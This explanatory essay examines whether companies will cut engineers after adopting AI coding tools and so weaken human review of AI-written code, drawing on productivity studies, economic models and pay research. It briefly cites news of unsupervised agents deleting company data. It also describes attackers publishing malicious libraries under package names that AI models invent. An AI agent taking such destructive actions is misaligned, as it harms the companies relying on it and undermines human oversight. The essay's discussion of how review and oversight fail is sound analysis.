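# Cutting engineering staff after AI coding tools arrive: commercial pressure and the loss of human checking

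## What is the worry, and what do engineers check?

AI coding tools are programs, built on language models, that write, explain and test software. They let a company produce more code with the same engineers, or the same amount with fewer, but people still have to check the results because the code usually looks right and is sometimes wrong. Some engineers say this arrangement works "until the MBA comes along", a saying with no known author. The MBA (Master of Business Administration, a common degree among managers) stands for any decision-maker, with or without the degree, who sees the payroll but not the work it pays for. Such a person may think the company doesn't need an engineer who spends the morning reading other people's code, because the budget doesn't show what that reading accomplishes.

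The worry is a chain of four claims, and any of them could be false:

1. The tools raise output per engineer.
2. Managers turn the gain into fewer engineers.
3. The engineers who remain check less, or check less well.
4. Failures follow, and they cost more than the company saved.

People who repeat the saying already accept that the tools work; they worry about what management will do next. People disagree about whether managers will cut staff. Some expect that cheaper software will make companies want more of it, and so more engineers to build it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a milder form of this view in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). He said that a company whose AI writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", who move to the hardest parts and to supervising the models.

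The claim about cost is easy to overlook. If a company cuts its staff, has a few more failures and still saves money overall, it has made a sound decision by its own standards. To judge whether it has saved money, one has to know what errors the departed engineers were catching and how much code now needs checking.

### Assistants and agents

An AI coding assistant suggests code under an engineer's direction. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies GitHub Copilot, which launched for companies in January 2023. Copilot completes the line or function the engineer is typing and answers questions about existing code in a chat window. The engineer sees each suggestion before accepting it.

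A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as finding and fixing a fault. It edits as many files as it needs, runs the code, and hands back a finished change (a proposed edit to the company's software, also called a pull request). The engineer may not look at any of it until the end. Anthropic's staff adopted this way of working quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they were copying short snippets from a chatbot in the years before 2025, and their agents now delegate hours of work to other agents.

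The difference between assistants and agents matters for the claim that output rises. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of engineers' work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted the tools early with firms that adopted them late or never. Assistants raised the number of lines of code by 12% and the number of changes by 5%, but either increase could be due to chance. Agents raised lines by 30% and changes by 23%, and those gains are statistically significant. Chen and Stratton also counted the tasks that teams closed once the code was live, and found only a small rise that could again be due to chance. For agents, they could rule out a gain of more than 12%. They attribute the gap between code written and tasks closed to code review, where the extra code piles up. So the tools, or at least the agents, raise the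 output of code, but up to March 2026 it was much less clear that they raised the output of working software. The models have improved since.

AI's share of new code is larger than those gains might suggest. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at his company at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024. Google's engineers still approve that code. The share is probably lower elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software firm Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated an average of 42% for 2025, including code that AI had only helped with.

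These shares are quite informative about how much code there is to read, but they are a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert a fraction of code into a gain in speed. AI tools also tend to write at length. In *Be a Luddite*, the programmer pragdave reports regularly seeing changes of tens of thousands of lines where a good developer would have needed fewer than a thousand.

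### One change, from request to live system

At a large company, new code must pass several checks before it reaches customers. Raymond and Dillon describe the usual ones: other engineers review the change, automated tests run on it, a scanner looks for security holes, and someone approves it for release. The order varies. To see what people contribute to this process, suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct the delivery address after they have paid.

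**Writing.** The engineer who takes the request will first ask what should happen if the parcel has already left, or if a thief has broken into the account and is redirecting somebody else's laptop. The request covers neither case, so a tool that follows it faithfully may build the feature without handling them. Tests will not expose the omission, because they compare the code with what somebody thought to ask for. This kind of failure can be very large. pragdave has seen teams deliver millions of lines of code, only for the business side to complain that the basic function it had asked for was missing.

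**Automated tests** run the new code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are good at catching changes that break existing features. But coding tools now write tests too, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test that should have exposed it. Tests can also miss errors that depend on timing. If a customer corrects an address just as the warehouse prints the label, the outcome may depend on which program finishes first. Programmers call this a race condition, and a test that runs one step at a time won't expose it. Adventures in Nodeland, a software developer's blog, says one reason to keep senior engineers is that they catch "subtle bugs that pass tests but fail at scale".

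A security scanner searches for known patterns, such as a password left in the code. It is worse at catching code that lets a thief into a customer's account, because that code is well formed and does what its author intended, but for the wrong person. One programmer in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) remarked that code for checking a user's identity looks correct to anyone who is not thinking like an attacker. The paper draws on blog posts and forum threads, so it can show what programmers believe about review but not how often they are right.

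The change now goes to **code review**, where an engineer who did not write it reads it and approves it or sends it back. The reviewer may need to know how the company's other systems work. For example, the warehouse software might never check an address again after printing the label. Nothing in the website's code records that rule, so the feature would pass its tests and still fail, but an engineer who has worked with the warehouse would know. The programmer ezyang (2025) describes a related dispute over AI-written code that contained too many safeguards. The model could easily have been made to remove them, but the colleague operating it did not agree that they were excessive. Such a disagreement can depend on a rule that holds across the whole system, which both people then have to understand.

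Review has purposes besides finding faults, and a count of bugs doesn't measure them. Agarwal and colleagues, summarizing research from before agents arrived, write that review also spreads knowledge through a team, brings newcomers in and gives the organization some control over what goes into its software.

When an agent writes the code, it is less clear who counts as the second reader. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result could be seen as reviewing the agent's work or as only looking over their own. In public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, Agarwal and colleagues report that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined by nobody except the person who had instructed the agent. The comparable figure for changes written by people was 21.5%. They also found that human review of agents' work became more common. In mid-2025 more than half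 of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review at all, but by early 2026 that share had fallen most of the way to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. They warn that whether independent review of agents' work is above or below the human level depends on whether the person who gave the instruction counts as a reviewer. Open projects are also an imperfect guide to companies. Some reviewers are now agents too, and Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on the site involves one.

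**Release.** At this stage, engineers check whether it is a good time to release the code more than whether the code is correct. A person may know that the biggest sale of the year starts tomorrow, or that nobody has worked out how to undo the change if it goes wrong. Large companies also restrict who may change a live system and log every change, partly to satisfy regulators, but these controls are useful only if the person who approves a release understands it.

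**On-call.** Once the change is live, responsibility for it passes to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour when a running system fails. Monitoring software raises an alarm if the site slows down or stops, but it may well miss the problem if the site runs normally while the shop sends parcels to the wrong street. Someone has to notice that a handful of odd complaints have the same cause, and must have the authority to switch the feature off. An engineer who reviewed the change already knows something about it, which helps in finding the cause.

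Much of this work is hard to see from outside the team. In *AI Is the Latest Pretext for Role Destruction in Tech*, genxjamerican (2026), a former senior manager of 12 to 18 engineers, says that a common account of the job leaves out duties such as leading the response to failures. When the employer removed layers of management in 2025, the manager went from supervising 7 people to 12, on top of the technical work. This is one person's account, and a critical one, but it shows how an organization chart can miss the people who keep a system running.

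AI is also taking over some of the on-call work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the machines and a short description of the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. The engineer only had to hand over the problem and judge the answer, which takes little time but requires someone who can tell whether the answer is good.

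### Doctorow's argument

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist who publishes the blog Pluralistic, has published the sharpest statement of the worry. In a lecture at the University of Washington in December 2025, published as Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, he argued that employers will dismiss people whose work AI cannot do, because "an AI salesman can convince your boss to fire you" even when the product is no substitute. An earlier Pluralistic post, *AI can't do your job* (2025), applied the argument to American federal workers, with Elon Musk as the salesman. Pluralistic's *Model collapse* (August 2026) again distinguishes whether AI can do a job from whether a boss believes it can, and argues that people get fired because of the boss's belief.

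Doctorow's main example in the lecture is a hospital. It could buy an AI that reads scans and have its radiologists take a second look wherever the AI disagreed with them. They would get through slightly fewer scans but miss fewer tumours. Doctorow thinks no investor is paying for that. In the pitch he imagines, the hospital dismisses nine in ten of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, pays half of that to the AI company and keeps the rest. The remaining radiologists sign off the AI's diagnoses at the machine's pace and take the blame when one is wrong. He calls such a worker a reverse centaur, because the person assists the machine instead of being assisted by it, as a centaur is.

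Doctorow makes the same argument about programmers. He says those who enjoy the tools are mostly experienced people who choose when to use them. Employers, he says, would rather dismiss many engineers and leave the rest to review what the AI writes, which is dull and difficult. One of his examples involves libraries, the ready-made components that programmers borrow. An AI may write code that calls for a library that does not exist but whose name fits the usual pattern. Attackers who can guess the name publish a malicious library under it, which the program then loads. A senior engineer might know the trick, but senior engineers are the most expensive, so Doctorow expects employers to dismiss them first.

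Parts of Doctorow's argument were doubtful from the start or have become less convincing. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer junior software engineers, while their hiring of experienced engineers held steady and departures did not rise. This is close to the reverse of what he predicted. His unqualified claim that AI cannot do the job is also much harder to defend for programming now that agents complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler argues that critics of this kind are wrong about what AI can do, but he still thinks the reverse centaur describes one of the main dangers.

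Miessler is probably right to separate the two, because the argument about checking holds even if the AI is good. Doctorow points out that people cannot stay alert for things that almost never happen. Airport screeners spot water bottles all day but miss the guns that government testers carry through, because they get practice spotting bottles but not guns. If the same is true of code review, a better tool makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because mistakes become rarer and the reviewer has less reason to expect one in the next change.

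## Why would a manager cut engineers once the tools arrive?

The simplest reason is that the same work appears to need fewer people. In an invented example, a company has 20 engineers who cost $250,000 each, or $5 million a year. It buys AI coding tools, and each engineer now produces 25% more. Since 20 ÷ 1.25 = 16, a manager concludes that 16 engineers can do the work of 20. Dismissing the other four saves $1 million a year.

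Those four also reviewed other people's changes and took turns on call. Suppose that without them the yearly chance of a $30 million failure, such as a long outage or a theft of customer records, goes up by 5 percentage points. The expected loss, averaged over many such years, then rises by 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million a year. That is more than the $1 million the cut saves, so the company should expect to lose money by making it.

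The cut will rarely look like a mistake. In 19 years out of 20 the extra failure does not happen, and the company is $1 million better off. A manager who moves on after three years has an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) of never seeing it, and even one who stayed for 13 years would more likely than not never see it. The company would need several hundred years of its own records to tell a 5% yearly risk from a 10% one. When a failure does happen, it will have some immediate cause, such as a faulty change, and nobody will be able to prove that one of the departed engineers would have caught it.

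The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 5 points. The cut breaks even at 3.3 points, and at 2 points it is sound, with an expected loss of only $600,000. No real company knows this figure to within a point or two. A manager who wants to cut can therefore choose a reassuring estimate in good faith, and an engineer who objects has no better estimate.

### What managers gain and what they see

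The bet can also be good for the manager even when it is bad for the company. Suppose the manager's bonus is a small share of the saving, say $50,000 a year. If the cut adds a 1-in-20 chance of a failure each year, the manager should expect to lose money only if being blamed for it would cost them more than $1 million. Few managers have that much to lose from one failure, especially if they have left the company by the time it happens.

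*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general account of this problem, which arises when a job has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. Factory workers on piece rates may make more pieces but let quality slip or neglect the machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill what is on the test and stop encouraging curiosity.

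Suppose a manager divides attention between cutting costs, t₁, and keeping the software sound, t₂, and the strain of the job depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The employer can measure the savings, x₁, but has no good measure of soundness, so pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for savings, β + αx₁. Moving an hour from t₂ to t₁ then raises the manager's pay without adding strain. With a plain salary (α = 0), the manager has no financial reason to favor either duty. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for any other duty that competes with it for attention.

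They also consider a worker who uses an asset whose value the accounts track badly. If the employer owns the asset, strong rewards for output encourage the worker to run it down. An engineering team's knowledge of its own software seems to fit this description, because it is very valuable to the company but doesn't appear on the balance sheet.

The theory also gives some reason to worry less. Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why firms rarely use strong bonuses, and their answer implies that sensible employers already see the danger. Such an employer would not tie a manager's pay to payroll savings. It might also put one person in charge of costs and another in charge of reliability, since under the model it is better to separate duties that are easy to measure from those that are not.

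Some managers will cut engineers even without a bonus for doing so, because they overrate the tools. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has observed that chief executives can now build a quick prototype themselves but do not see the 90% of the work that turns it into a finished product (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*).

An organization can also make the bad bet gradually, through the small steps that Rasmussen (1997) described in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. Rasmussen, who worked on industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured daily work as a point moving in a space with three edges. Past the first edge the firm goes bankrupt, past the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy and staff push it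 away from overwork, and both pushes tend to move it toward the safety edge. The point wanders because safety campaigns push back and people try out shortcuts, but overall it drifts toward unsafe work.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. Different people had decided on the ship's equipment, its loads, the number of passengers, the schedule and the docking procedure. Each was trying to save time or money in their own area, and none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used up. Similarly, a software company's finance department might leave two vacancies open, a team leader might waive the second approval for small changes, and reviewers with longer queues might read a little faster. The team would then be reviewing less carefully, although nobody had decided that it should.

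Rasmussen based this model on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. It explains how a firm can reach the limit of safe operation, but we can't use it to estimate how many firms under the same pressure stop in time. Software teams also have an advantage over ferry crews because they can often undo a bad change within minutes.

### The AI bill and the competition

The tools also cost money, and the company may cut payroll to pay for them. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. They write that a large organization's bill for agents can run into millions of dollars a year. They also cite a press report that Meta's heaviest user used 281 billion tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge) in 30 days. At list prices, that could have cost more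 than $1.4 million.

That user is an extreme case, but a much smaller bill could also lead to cuts. If the tools cost $50,000 per engineer per year, the team of 20 in the example spends another $1 million, the pay of four engineers. A manager with a fixed budget may then cut four jobs to pay for the AI, whether or not it can do their work. It is hard to say how often this happens. Narayanan and Kapoor see a related motive at companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, which they think are moving staff from older products to the one growing fastest.

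Competition adds to the pressure. If a rival cuts engineers and lowers its prices, a company that keeps its own looks overstaffed in 19 years out of 20. Investors may take the same view. For example, the payments company Block's share price jumped when it announced in February 2026 that it would cut nearly half its staff.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how competition makes firms cut too many jobs even though all of them can see the harm coming. The harm in the model is lost sales rather than lost checking, because dismissed workers spend less and every firm sells less as a result. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, so the firm saves $70 by switching. On the paper's illustrative assumptions, the dismissed worker spends $35 less on the industry's products. If the industry has ten equal firms, only $3.50 of that loss falls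 on the firm that made the cut.

Each further task costs more to automate than the last, and a firm stops when the added cost equals the gain. A firm acting alone stops when automating one more task costs $66.50, but the ten firms would earn the most together if each stopped at $35. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where s is the saving per task, ℓ the lost demand, N the number of firms and k the rate at which the cost of automating one more task rises. The share that maximizes the owners' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. With these figures, when the number of firms is very large, each firm automates twice that share.

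The model doesn't explain well why software companies dismiss engineers. Engineers are a tiny share of most software companies' customers, and the basic version holds each firm's output fixed, so firms can't respond to cheaper software by making more of it. But the same reasoning may apply to checking. Suppose that customers bear half the cost of the $30 million failure. The company's own expected loss is then $750,000 a year, which is less than the $1 million it saves. The company now expects to gain from the cut, so even a manager who stayed for 30 years and fully understood the risk would make it.

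### Why a company might keep all 20

The calculation behind the manager's cut from 20 engineers to 16 assumed that the company would want the same amount of software as before. But people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose each engineer now produces A times as much as before, for the same wage. The labor in a given piece of software then costs 1/A of what it used to. If the price falls in proportion, buyers will want A^e times as much software. Each engineer produces A times as much, so the number of engineers needed, compared with before, is

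A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1).

For a team that started with 20 engineers, the formula gives these numbers:

| Price elasticity (e) | Engineers needed if each produces 25% more | Engineers needed if each produces twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 22.4 | 28.3 |

With a 25% productivity gain, staff fall by about 11% if the elasticity e is 0.5 and rise by about 12% if it is 1.5. The manager's figure of 16 is correct only if e is zero, meaning that people want no more software however far its price falls. Better tools widen the gap between these outcomes, so the elasticity matters more.

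The formula simplifies by treating engineers' pay as the only cost and assuming that buyers get the whole saving. A company that keeps the saving as profit gives its customers no reason to buy more. Many companies write software for their own use. That software has no price, so e instead stands for how many postponed projects become worth doing. Still, the main idea is standard economics. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) write that productivity gains can raise employment when lower prices lead people to buy much more.

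So far, demand for software seems to have grown faster than developers' productivity. In the Boston University report *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) counts a record 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Output per developer, adjusted for prices, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output has grown faster still, at about 9.3% a year, so companies have needed more developers.

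Bessen calls the recent rise in productivity only suggestive because it rests on three years of data. The figures also do not measure how strongly demand for software responds to price. Demand would probably have grown anyway as smartphones and online shopping spread, and lower prices cannot explain all of the growth. But the profession did not shrink when output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and Bessen finds it hard to see why another 50% rise would shrink it.

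Bessen thinks software employment could fall, as textile employment did, if people stopped wanting new products or if nobody were needed to make them. Machines removed most of the labor from cloth-making during the 19th century, yet textile employment grew for over a century because people bought so much more cloth as it became cheaper. By the middle of the 20th century, people had all the cloth they wanted, so further automation reduced jobs.

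Early evidence is mixed on how much more software people want. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) tracks the public registries where programmers publish ready-made components. After agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages reached 23% on the main registry for Python and 123% on the one for Rust. The paper does not establish that agents caused this growth or that the packages are useful. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, whereas businesses still have many tasks that software could take over. That seems plausible, but Demirer and colleagues have no data on the business part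 of the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against cutting engineers. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich": deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing and taking responsibility for the result. They argue that AI has compressed the building stage, but that the other two still need people who understand the code and the business. Building was never most of the job, and they cite a 2019 paper in which estimates of the time developers spend coding ranged from 9% to 61%. If AI cannot replace engineers and cheaper software increases demand, companies will need more engineers.

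They also argue that layoffs are a poor way to save money even when a company needs fewer people. Dismissed engineers take with them the unwritten knowledge that makes the tools useful. The company has to pay severance and may have to hire again, and morale suffers. Ordinary turnover would reduce staff within a few years at much less cost. This is a good argument against sudden layoffs, but losing a reviewer who resigns and is not replaced reduces human checking as much as dismissing one.

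Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they answer commentators who think companies will find it too expensive to keep paying people to control AI. They argue that stories of unsupervised agents deleting company data make the news because they are unusual, and that liability law and regulation already push companies to keep people accountable. But failures are unusual in the 20-engineer example too, and the cut is still a mistake. One would expect little bad news for years after a bad decision. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has good data on how often companies use AI for important work without proper supervision. As AI becomes more reliable, it also becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to oversee it well, according to a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite.

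### How large is the gain?

The 25% in the example is close to several published estimates. A randomized trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found an average gain of 26%, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. That trial tested an early assistant. For agents, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who started using them in January 2026 merged 24% more changes into their projects' main code through April than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%). These engineers already had AI in their editing software, so the 24% is on top of any gain from that.

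A manager who applied the Microsoft interval directly to a team of 20 would conclude that 15 to 17.5 engineers were enough. But the engineers in the study chose to adopt the tools, and the comparison with colleagues who did not may not account for every difference between the two groups. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that counting merged changes favors small, frequent ones and may miss declines in quality, such as needless complexity. Mohamed, Assi and Guizani (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity*, reviewed 39 studies published before 2025. Most reported gains, but their findings on code quality conflicted, and few followed whole teams or covered long periods.

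The gain from AI coding tools shrinks closer to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who used every kind of tool, from assistants to fully independent agents, saved 180% more edits to their projects but put out only 30% more releases, meaning finished versions for people to use. On their own, agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

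Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that follows the writing of code, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that comes after it, which makes the two strong complements. At zero, extra code would be useless without matching human effort, while at 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of people.

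A simplified version of their model shows what this implies for the 20 engineers. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into everything else, set both to 1 before the tools arrive, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

However much code the AI writes, output cannot rise by more than 26% unless human effort rises too. Keeping output at its old level takes at least 79% of the old human effort, or about 16 of the 20 engineers. In this version, the manager's first four cuts would not change output, but no improvement in writing code would make up for losing a fifth engineer. The equal weights are invented, and a tool that also took over the reviewing would change the result.

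Estimates based on time are even less certain. In early 2025, when AI tools were much weaker, a well-known trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results could be due to chance. METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

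Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that developers in the first trial had felt faster while working more slowly. Some of the large claims are probably true on some days. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days people worked on Codex, the estimate for one person's work that day was more than 24 hours.

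Newer models do not automatically raise these numbers. In June 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then a new Anthropic model, for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on a weaker one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who had used the weaker model throughout. Access to Fable 5 was associated with a 1.4 percentage point increase in the share of changes merged within a week, a difference that could be due to chance. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more changes per week than those who did not, which could also be due to chance.

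Both comparisons are between AI models, so they cannot show what AI adds over working without it. Developers were also already merging well over 90% of their changes, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have produced better code without affecting either measure. A manager likewise cannot use a count of merged changes to find out whether anyone is still checking them, because the count would probably go up if a team stopped reviewing altogether.

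That is a problem for a manager who uses the count of changes to decide how many engineers to keep. Chen and Stratton's figures on tasks closed after the code was live ruled out a gain from agents of more than 12%. If the gain is 12%, 16 engineers can do the work of only about 18, which still leaves the team short by two people's work. Engineers can easily save time by reviewing less carefully, because a change counts the same whether a colleague skimmed it or understood it.

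## Do managers with business degrees treat staff differently?

The saying blames MBAs for bad bets on staffing, though managers without business degrees can make them too. The closest thing to a test of that charge is *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025), a study of what happened to workers in the US and Denmark when a chief executive with a business degree took over from one without. Pay then grew more slowly than at similar firms, but the firms did not employ fewer people. The American Economic Review, a leading economics journal, has accepted the paper for publication.

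### Before and after the appointment

The American data cover about 9,900 listed companies between 1980 and 2020, and the Danish data cover private-sector firms with more than five employees from 1995 to 2011. Acemoglu and colleagues call a chief executive a "business manager" if they hold any business degree, including a bachelor's. In the US, the share of listed companies' workers employed at firms run by business managers rose from 35% in 1989 to 55% in 2016.

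During the study, 1,300 American firms and 2,366 Danish ones appointed their first business manager. Acemoglu and colleagues compared them with firms that never had one, allowing for trends in each industry, region and size of firm. Pay at the two groups had moved in parallel before the appointment. Five years after it, the differences were as follows:

| | US | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per worker | 6.2% lower | 2.6% lower |
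| Earnings of workers who stayed | 8.4% lower | 2.7% lower |
| Labor's share of income | 5 points lower | 3.4 points lower |
| Output, employment and investment | no clear change | no clear change |

Labor's share is the part of a firm's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) that goes to its workers. The American records do not include value added, so the 5-point figure is converted from pay as a share of sales, which fell by 1.7 points from an average of 26%. That is a drop of about 7%, and 7% of the usual 65% labor share is roughly 5 points.

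"Lower" here means lower than at the comparison firms. Business managers rarely cut anyone's pay in dollars, but gave smaller raises. Shareholders got much of the difference. Return on assets, a measure of profit, rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries, and American firms paid out more in dividends and share buybacks. The managers themselves earned 2.5% more than comparable chief executives in the US and 9.7% more in Denmark.

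### Is the degree responsible?

A board that already means to hold down wages might appoint a business manager to do it, in which case the board's plan, rather than the appointment, would explain the lower pay. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked at appointments that followed a retirement or a death, since a company in trouble does not choose when those happen. In Denmark, earnings were again about 3% lower five years after 276 retirements and 14 deaths. After retirements in the United States, they were 5.2% lower.

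The board still chooses the successor, so the researchers also used the makeup of American boards. When a chief executive retires, a board is much more likely to appoint a business manager if more of its outside directors have business degrees. Pay at those companies followed the same path as elsewhere before the retirement, and its growth slowed only afterwards, which suggests that the new chief executive caused the slowdown.

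Once one firm appoints its first manager with a business degree, others of the same size in the same industry and region tend to follow. In another test, reported in their appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues used this pattern to predict appointments and found effects about 50% larger. They suspect that managers without the degree were copying the same methods. This test is weaker than the one using boards because something else that affected the whole group of firms could have changed both hiring and pay, although the results held up when they allowed for several such possibilities.

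Replacing one non-business manager with another had no similar effect on pay, which suggests that a change of boss alone does not explain the result. Appointing someone with an economics or engineering degree had no similar effect either, though the researchers could check this only in Denmark.

This is good evidence that appointing a manager with a business degree slows pay growth. It is weaker evidence that the degree causes the behaviour, because people inclined to hold down pay may be more likely to study business. In an earlier draft, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) tried to separate the two explanations using Danish school records. Teenagers were more likely to study business if pupils with similar grades in the year above them at the same school had done so. Those older pupils should have no other influence on how a firm pays its staff decades later. Managers who had studied business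 because of this influence still paid 3.9% less, so the education itself seemed to matter. The 2025 version omits this test and leaves the question to another paper.

Business school teaching may be part of the reason. In Denmark, employees' earnings fell by 3.6% under managers who got their business degrees after 1980 and by 1.1% under those who graduated earlier. The doctrine that a company exists to enrich its shareholders was more widespread after 1980. American companies also wrote more about shareholder value and cost-cutting in their annual reports after a manager with a business degree arrived, and continued to do so after that manager left.

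### Who gets the extra money?

Firms run by business managers might simply have had less to share. To rule this out, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at what managers did with good luck from abroad. Suppose a Danish pump maker sends 70% of its exports to Germany and 30% to Sweden, and the two countries import equal amounts of pumps. If German imports from everywhere except Denmark rise by 20% and Swedish imports stay flat, the firm's predicted exports rise by 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. The general formula for firm j in year t is

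predicted exports = Σ s × M,

summed over every product and country. Here s is the share of the firm's exports that came from selling that product to that country before the study began, and M is what the country now buys of it from the rest of the world. The chief executive of the pump maker did nothing to cause the German boom, so any difference in what happens to wages afterwards says something about the chief executive.

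When such a boom raised value added per worker by 10%, non-business managers raised wages by 1.7%, while the estimated raise under business managers was zero. The two groups increased sales, employment and investment by similar amounts, so business managers were no better at using the opportunity. When exports fell, neither group cut wages. The American results look similar but are less certain, because exports matter less to the firms in that sample.

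Like an export boom, AI coding tools can raise what each engineer produces. If managers with business degrees handle that gain as they handled the gain from exports, their engineers will keep their jobs but get little of the extra money. This is a guess, because all the pay records predate the tools.

### What this means for engineering teams

*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* measures pay and profit across whole firms. It has no data on engineering layoffs, code review or safety. It also covers chief executives, while the person who decides how a team reviews code is usually several levels below them.

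Still, the result on employment counts against a literal reading of the saying. In one version of the American estimates, the average change in employment was almost zero, with a margin of error of about 6% either way. If business managers typically cut their whole staff by a fifth, like the manager who went from 20 engineers to 16, the cut would have shown up in that average. A cut to engineers alone might not have, at a firm where they were a small part of the staff.

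A firm's staff can also change while its headcount stays the same. Departures in the US rose by 4.4 percentage points after a manager with a business degree took over, and workers in the better-paid half were more likely to leave. The firms mostly replaced them with people of similar pay and education. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the loss of skilled workers may have cancelled out any improvements the new managers made. In software, this turnover could seriously harm review, because a new engineer with the same salary and degree would not know, for example, that the warehouse system never checks an address twice.

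Not all of this turnover is due to business managers. Departures also rose when a chief executive without a business degree replaced a business manager, but by half as much, and high earners were no more likely to leave than before.

### Pressure to meet a forecast

Investors compare listed companies' quarterly earnings with analysts' forecasts, which puts pressure on chief executives whatever they studied. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 others. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings. Most would also avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast. The executives preferred to change how the business ran rather than use the freedom that accounting rules allow, perhaps because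 the Enron scandal had made any adjustment to the books look suspect.

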